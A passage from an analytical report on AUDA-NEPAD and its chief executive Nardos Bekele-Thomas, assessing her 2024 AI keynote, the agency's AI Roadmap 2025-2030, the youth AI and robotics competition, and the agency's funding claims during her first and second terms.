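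They also call the Commission's process "rushed and opaque" and regard the strategy mainly as a tool for United Nations negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, an agreement that member states adopted in September 2024. Their best evidence is a speech in which Moussa Faki Mahamat, then the Commission's chairperson, told the Executive Council that the strategy and a companion document on digital policy would serve as "advocacy instruments" in those talks. That purpose explains the hurry, but a document written for a negotiation can still guide governments afterwards, and this one calls for them to write national plans. The duplication is harder to defend, since the agency's experts had spent almost two years on their drafts, while the Commission wrote most of its strategy in a few months.

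### Bekele-Thomas makes the case for AI

Bekele-Thomas gave her fullest statement on AI in Addis Ababa, a month after the Executive Council's endorsement. The text of her keynote in *AI for Good in Africa* (Bekele-Thomas, 2024) is dated 21 August, but the Ethiopian News Agency's *AI Transformative Power in Addressing Africa's Multifaceted Challenges* (2024) gives the date as 20 August. She welcomed the Commission's strategy as the continent's vision for AI. A Commission official spoke at the same meeting on Abou-Zeid's behalf (African Union, 2024).

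It is unclear exactly when she made AI a priority. She did not mention it in her published remarks at the handover in May 2022. The agency's announcements about the workshops in Kigali and Addis Ababa and the unveiling in February 2024 quote its staff and outside experts but not her. AUDA-NEPAD's *Habari* (2023), its March newsletter, reports that a colleague spoke in her place at an event about technology and school meals. The keynote shows that she had taken up the subject by August 2024, more than two years after her staff and the panel began work on the strategy.

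She mainly argues that AI can help Africa reach the goals of Agenda 2063 sooner. Like Mayaki, she points to mobile phones as a precedent. By her figures, Africa has 24% of the world's disease burden but only 1% of government health spending. Her health examples are William Wasswa, a member of APET who uses AI to detect cervical cancer in Uganda, and a Kenyan start-up whose virtual clinic answers patients' questions. In farming, she describes South African systems that monitor soil, predict the weather, detect crop diseases and adjust irrigation. She says they raise yields and save resources, but gives no measurements.

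Her case for AI in education is weaker. She believes that AI could adapt lessons to each pupil, on a continent where about 33 million children are out of school. But her examples are an AI faculty in Egypt, a South African research centre and a Google-supported graduate programme in Rwanda, which all train AI specialists. She does not cite a school where AI has improved children's learning. A better example is the use of AI to map more than 410 million buildings and 17 million kilometres of roads in Africa. This mapping helps aid organisations find communities in need, and people could not have done it by hand in any reasonable time.

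She describes several obstacles. She says just over 40% of Africans use the internet, with large gaps between towns and the countryside, and many lack basic digital skills. Some countries have AI strategies, but many others have no clear rules, and many countries have weak data protection laws. AI systems trained on biased data may treat vulnerable groups unfairly, and systems that ignore local languages and cultures may worsen inequality.

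### Common policy and investment

To address these obstacles, Bekele-Thomas proposes a framework she calls "U-NITE", which stands for unified policies, national investments, inclusive growth, technological empowerment and economic advancement. Common policies would remove barriers to cross-border projects and to investment in digital infrastructure. Governments would invest according to a shared plan, and the new infrastructure would allow AI to spread. She expects this to create jobs and benefit marginalised communities.

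The first step makes economic sense. A company that sells a diagnostic tool in ten countries may have to satisfy ten sets of rules on health data. With one set, it would spend less on lawyers and could offer investors a larger market. But investors also need reliable electricity, trained staff and customers who can pay, and common rules provide none of these. Bekele-Thomas gives no example of an investor who stayed away because rules differed between African countries. The last three parts of U-NITE are results she hopes for, so they give governments little idea of what to do.

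African governments have a poor record of adopting common digital rules. In 2014 the African Union adopted a convention on cybersecurity and data protection. Yilma and Wodajo recount that member states avoided ratifying it for ten years and instead wrote national laws modelled on European ones. AUDA-NEPAD cannot force them to adopt common rules this time. Agreeing on rules too early is also a risk. At the February 2024 event, Josiah Mugambi warned that premature regulation could stifle AI. Mugambi is a technology adviser at Ele-vate AI, the agency's partner in a competition for young inventors.

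Bekele-Thomas cited PIDA, the continental infrastructure programme, as evidence of progress on infrastructure. She said that most of the digital projects in its first action plan were under way and that 17 countries had gained fibre-optic connections. She put digital capacity at about 9 terabits, against a target of 6 terabits by 2020, and said broadband penetration had passed 25%, against a target of 10% by 2040. Reaching the broadband target 16 years early suggests that the planners set it too low, though it may also be an achievement. She credited the results jointly to the agency, the Commission, the African Development Bank and the United Nations Economic Commission for Africa, without separating their work from what governments and telephone companies had built on their own.

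### The risks she leaves out

In the keynote, Bekele-Thomas discusses the risks of bias, exclusion, weak privacy and falling behind other continents. She does not discuss the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI systems and be unable to direct or stop them, and she does not mention cyberattacks, disinformation or the use of AI to watch political opponents. She lists police use of AI to detect gunshots in South Africa and Uganda among the signs of progress, but does not ask what else the police might do with such technology.

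Other African officials and institutions had already raised these subjects. In 2021 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights called on states to maintain human control over AI. At a ministers' meeting before the July 2024 Executive Council, one speaker wanted the world to consider Africa's needs when dealing with the "alignment problem", the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend (African Union, 2024). AUDA-NEPAD had itself warned in *A New Dawn* about hacking, surveillance and authoritarian governments.

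The strangest omission is job losses. Bekele-Thomas promised that AI would create jobs, but did not consider how many it might remove. Digital Policy Alert's *African Union Development Agency adopted White Paper for AI* (2024) records that on 4 June, eleven weeks before the speech, the agency adopted a separate white paper on AI and the future of work, which dealt with disruption to employment and dependence on foreign technology. A speech titled "AI for Good" will naturally concentrate on benefits, but officials who heard only this speech would have had an incomplete picture of the risks her own agency had identified.

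### What she committed the agency to

The keynote contains four main commitments, at different stages of preparation:

- **A continental mechanism on AI governance.** The agency was developing a "one-stop resource" for AI policies, legal instruments and good practice, covering data privacy, ethics and regulation.
- **A digital readiness index.** This would assess each country's infrastructure, regulation, skills and capacity for innovation, to help governments decide where to invest and what to reform.
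- **A youth competition in AI and robotics.** The agency had already launched this with Ele-vate AI, the government of Tanzania, the Arab Bank for Economic Development in Africa and others. It had received more than 1,000 applications and planned an award ceremony for October 2024.
- **A conference on AI in healthcare.** The agency and its partners, including the government of Egypt and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, planned to hold this in June 2025 and produce guidelines for AI in health.

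She also said the agency would support the Union's data governance framework and aimed to launch final versions of the white paper and roadmap, but she gave no date for either.

As she described it, the governance mechanism would be a reference library for officials and would not govern anything. Such a library is within the agency's powers and could help a ministry writing its first AI policy. The index could also be useful, but several organisations already publish such rankings, and the white paper relies on one of them. She did not explain what a new index would add. In the speech, she gave no deadline or budget for either project.

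The competition was the furthest along of Bekele-Thomas's promises. It was open to people aged 15 to 35 and offered prizes of $5,000, $3,000 and $2,000 in each of ten categories. The 30 prizes totaled $100,000, enough to encourage young inventors but too little to build many companies. The healthcare conference is the easiest promise to check, because she named a month for it and a document that the agency was to produce.

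## 2025-2026: the AI roadmap, a larger budget and the test of delivery

AUDA-NEPAD finished its AI Roadmap 2025-2030 in February 2025, six months after Bekele-Thomas's keynote. In it, the agency promises to turn the Continental AI Strategy into "actionable steps", with timelines, funding and a way to measure progress. APET, the expert panel, guided the work. The agency does not list Bekele-Thomas among the contributors, and she did not write a foreword.

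### What the agency proposed

The body of the roadmap has six pillars, which are the white paper's six themes under slightly different names. The summary lists five because it combines the economy and partnerships pillars.

The work would come in two phases. From 2025 to 2027, governments would write AI rules and open regulatory sandboxes, universities would add AI courses, and pilot projects would test AI in farming, education and health. From 2028 to 2030, governments would use AI much more widely, including in customs, biometric identity systems and "predictive governance" in justice, taxation and procurement. Mistakes in some of these fields could deprive people of their liberty or their access to public services. The agency asks governments to monitor the systems for fairness and transparency.

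The plans for running and paying for the main proposals vary in detail:

| Proposal | Who would run it | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fund ($200 million over five years) | Part of a wider African fund for education, science, technology and innovation, with AUDA-NEPAD leading the fundraising | Member states, sovereign wealth funds, development banks, donors and private investors |
| Grant fund ($100 million over five years) | No manager named | No specific funders named |
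| Monitoring dashboard | AUDA-NEPAD, with the Commission, regional economic communities and national AI bodies | No budget |
| AI governance advisory council | No host or appointing authority named | No budget |

The agency says in one place that the investment fund would give grants and seed money, and in another that it would buy shares and make loans. The difference matters to potential contributors because a fund that makes loans may get its money back.

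The dashboard would show each country's progress in adopting, regulating and investing in AI. Governments would have to supply much of the information, and the agency cannot compel them to do so. The roadmap also leaves unclear where they would send it, naming an "AU AI Secretariat" in one chapter and a different secretariat in another.

The advisory council would give expert guidance on bias, transparency and AI safety. But the risks the agency says it would track are mainly missing laws, scarce computing power and a shortage of specialists, which are mostly obstacles to adopting AI rather than harms AI might cause. A separate section on measuring AI's impact covers bias and cybersecurity, and proposes working with the International Labour Organization on employment.

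### Carrying out the strategy or repeating it

The Commission accepts that the agency helps carry out the Continental AI Strategy. In April 2025 its new chairperson, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, said the African Union was helping governments with the strategy through AUDA-NEPAD and other institutions, according to Future Media News (2025). The help included technical advice on AI policy and meetings about regulation. The roadmap divides the work similarly, with the agency leading implementation, the Commission and the regional communities aligning policies, and national governments passing the laws.

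The roadmap's history makes it look less like a plan for carrying out the African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024). AUDA-NEPAD had drafted a version for 2024-2033 before the Executive Council endorsed the strategy, and the final version covers a shorter period but keeps the same themes. None of the three agency employees credited in the strategy is credited in the roadmap. Credits can be incomplete, but the agency seems to have made little use of the staff who knew the strategy best.

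The roles also overlap. The agency and the Commission would both monitor what governments do about AI and help align national rules. The heads of state had twice asked the two bodies to avoid this sort of duplication.

Most of the milestones are too general to count as a plan of action. The agency wants governments to launch sandboxes and universities to teach AI, but it does not say which countries should go first or how many should have finished by 2027. It would count the member states with AI strategies and measure the share of national income spent on AI research, but it sets no target for either, so in 2030 it could present almost any figure as progress. The proposals for funding and monitoring add something to the Commission's strategy, but much of the rest is a second set of recommendations to the same governments.

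Bekele-Thomas has criticised an earlier African Union plan for similar faults. In African Renaissance Podcast's *16th Africa Day Lecture*, an interview for Africa Day 2026, she described reviewing the first ten-year plan for Agenda 2063 after she took office. She said that nobody had costed it or allowed for shocks, that some member states did not know it existed, and that governments had carried out only 37% of it. The agency costed the second ten-year plan at $8.3 trillion.

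By her standard, the AI roadmap is also weak on costs. The agency gives amounts for the two funds and for the prizes in a proposed competition, but not for the pilots, university courses, data centres or supercomputers. The roadmap is better on preparing for shocks, since the agency plans to review AI policy every year as the technology changes.

### What became of the 2024 promises

Bekele-Thomas said in her keynote that the agency aimed to launch the roadmap, and it did so within six months. The competition for young inventors also went ahead and is now an annual event.

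The first awards took place in Dar es Salaam. MedicoPRESS's *Tanzania Dominates Africa AI, Robotics Competition With 3D-Hand & PPR Solution* reports more than 1,000 entries, 30 finalists and only four winners. The agency had planned 30 prizes, so the article may have left out the lesser ones. One winning project, from the Democratic Republic of Congo, used brain signals to steer a four-wheeled toy, as a first step towards helping people who have lost the use of their limbs. Another, a Tanzanian artificial hand that runs on a mobile phone battery, won the award for AI and robotics in healthcare, although its makers were still exploring how to add AI to it.

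The second competition, in Cape Town in 2025, drew 3,257 applications, about three times as many as the first. PC Tech Magazine's *Geraldine Gloria Kyazze Wins Presidential Award* (2025) reports that Bekele-Thomas attended the ceremony with President Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa and Youssouf. Kyazze, from Uganda, came third in the top category with an app that combines a patient's records from different clinics and warns of health risks.

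Egypt hosted the third edition of the youth AI competition. The call for entries on the website Innovation Bridge set the ceremony for 12-13 October 2026, but the organisers held it on 2 October, alongside an African Union summit in New Alamein. The top prize went to an Egyptian device that uses AI to help wheelchair users move more safely, according to Xinhua's *مصر.. اختتام النسخة الثالثة من المسابقة الرئاسية الأفريقية للشباب في الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Prizes totalled $120,000 across 12 categories, or $10,000 each, the same as in the first year.

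The competition is the best evidence that Bekele-Thomas's agency can deliver something in AI. It has run for three years, with a new host government each time, and now attracts far more applicants. Its larger purpose is to help inventors turn prototypes into products, and the organisers offer mentoring and introductions to investors. None of these reports gives the number of earlier winners who have raised money or sold anything, which would be a better measure of success than the number of applications.

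Daily News Egypt's *Egypt to Host Africa's First AI Healthcare Conference* announced the conference for 24-27 June 2025 in Cairo, as part of a larger medical exhibition. An Egyptian procurement authority and the consultancy Moharram & Partners were to lead it, with AUDA-NEPAD as one of several collaborators. The announcement cannot show whether the guidelines on AI in health followed. Bekele-Thomas had also hoped to set up ways to oversee AI in health and give redress to people it harmed, which would be much harder than holding a conference.

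The digital readiness index seems to have been renamed the "AU AI Readiness Index" in the roadmap. It would assess much the same things, including infrastructure, regulation and the workforce. The agency had not yet developed the index in February 2025. It planned to build on existing frameworks, and its monitoring plans draw on UNESCO's method of assessing countries' readiness for AI. This would avoid some duplication, but it also makes Africa's need for its own index less obvious.

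The roadmap does not name the continental mechanism on AI governance, the promised library of laws and good practice. The dashboard would serve part of the library's purpose by tracking national rules. The agency makes the Commission and the regional communities responsible for running platforms to share good practice. It may have reassigned the library or continued it as a separate project. Bekele-Thomas's remaining promise, to support the Union's framework for data governance, was too open-ended to check.

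### What the agency wants done by 2027

The first phase of the roadmap runs to the end of 2027, so it is too early to call its proposals failures. The AI investment fund is the least likely to succeed. In February 2022 the heads of state asked AUDA-NEPAD to have a general development fund running by the end of 2023. Four years later, African Business reported only that the agency had "initiated work towards" an African Union Development Fund. If a fund backed directly by heads of state takes this long, a specialised AI fund is unlikely to be ready by 2027.

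A permanent advisory council could fall under the moratorium on new structures that the Executive Council cited in 2024, unless the agency used an existing body, most obviously APET.

The agency also wants an annual AI challenge for start-ups and universities, modelled on contests run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Prizes would range from $100,000 to $2 million. The youth competition is too small to replace this, with prizes totalling little more than $100,000.

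### A second term and a larger budget

The Assembly renewed Bekele-Thomas's mandate for four years at its session of 14-15 February 2026, crediting her with strengthening the agency's management, programmes and fundraising. It also made President João Lourenço of Angola chair of the Orientation Committee in place of Egypt's president, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi.

The main evidence for Bekele-Thomas's fundraising is a tenfold increase in money, but she and the agency have described the figures differently. Partner content in African Business, which amounts to the agency's own account, says "revenue inflows" rose from about $30 million to over $300 million during her first term. New African's *From vision to delivery* (2026), also partner content, gives the same figures for the "programme portfolio". Bekele-Thomas told the podcast that the agency had $30 million "all in all" for programmes and operations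 when she arrived.

Revenue is money received, usually over a year, while a portfolio can include the full value of projects that last several years. If the $300 million covered five-year projects, the agency might spend only $60 million of it a year. Comparing the full $300 million with the 2022 budget would then greatly exaggerate the agency's growth. The agency has probably grown a good deal, but only audited accounts for each year would show whether it grew tenfold.

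Most of the money comes from outside the African Union. Bekele-Thomas said the Union provides about $6 million and funds only a third of the agency's 166 posts. Nigeria and Angola have been the only consistent voluntary contributors, with some help from Equatorial Guinea. South Africa, the host country, had not been paying, though its deputy president had promised to address this. Bekele-Thomas called African funding "pathetic" and asked why African governments did not trust the institutions they had created.

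She also told the podcast that the agency had mobilised $86 billion for infrastructure by "de-risking", which means preparing projects and reducing their risks so that investors will fund them. Her most detailed example is a financing summit in Luanda, where African development banks chose 13 of 69 projects and committed $1.2 billion, plus $100 million for preparation. The $86 billion is about 70 times that, and because she did not break it down, it is impossible to judge how much of it the agency brought in.

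Her next aim is to make AUDA-NEPAD a $1 billion organisation by 2029. She told partners that this was "a proxy for the scale of delivery capacity" that Africa's plans require, and New African describes the figure as a target for the programme portfolio. Fourteen governments have asked the agency to open national offices, which suggests demand for its services. But the portfolio would have to more than triple in about three years, and the agency depends heavily on external funding, which Youssouf warned at the February summit was declining.

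The two AI funds in the roadmap would together need $300 million over five years, about as much as the agency's whole portfolio. Neither African Business nor Bekele-Thomas's interview gives the amount the agency now spends on AI.

### The place of AI in the second term

African Business lists six priorities that the Assembly endorsed in February 2026: human capital, agriculture and food, climate and the environment, health, industrialisation, and infrastructure. AI is not on the list, though it could contribute to all six, and the agency's infrastructure work already includes digital networks. Still, an AI project will have to compete with roads, clinics and power lines for money and attention, and no priority on the list guarantees it a share.

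The summit's theme was water and sanitation. In the African Union's account of the opening, only the Ethiopian prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, mentions AI, citing his country's AI institute and its plans for an AI university. The Union has continued to discuss AI, however, and in 2025 took part in a high-level dialogue in Ethiopia on using AI for prosperity, which built on the Commission's strategy, according to the African Union (2025).

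In 2026 Bekele-Thomas emphasized much the same things as the Assembly. In the Africa Day interview she spoke at length about infrastructure, health, pension funds and trade between countries, and neither she nor the interviewer mentioned AI. When she summed up the agency's task for its partners in Addis Ababa, she named economic transformation, productive jobs, food systems, the environment and African financing. This is weak evidence that she has lost interest in AI, since an interviewer's questions and an audience of donors both influence what a speaker covers. But it suggests AI is not among the first things she thinks of when she explains the agency's purpose.

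For NEPAD's 25th anniversary, the radio programme Africa World Hour's *Agenda 2063* interviewed Amine Idriss, the agency's director of infrastructure, about using AI responsibly. In February 2025 the agency and a research institute planned an event on AI, biotechnology and blockchain at the African Union summit, with Bekele-Thomas among the expected guests. AFIDEP's *Harnessing research, innovation, and emerging technologies for a resilient future* (2025) mentions the launch there of a study of technology in healthcare, but not the AI roadmap, which the agency completed that month.

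The 2026 interview gives some idea of how she might pursue the common AI rules she called for in 2024. She was proud of a programme that brought together Africa's medicines regulators, compared their laws and produced a model law, and credited it with leading to the African Medicines Agency. She wanted to repeat this in every sector, but said it had worked because the Gates Foundation and other donors paid for it. AI would be harder because the medicines programme could start with regulators who were already doing the job, while most African countries had no dedicated AI policy when AUDA-NEPAD wrote its roadmap.
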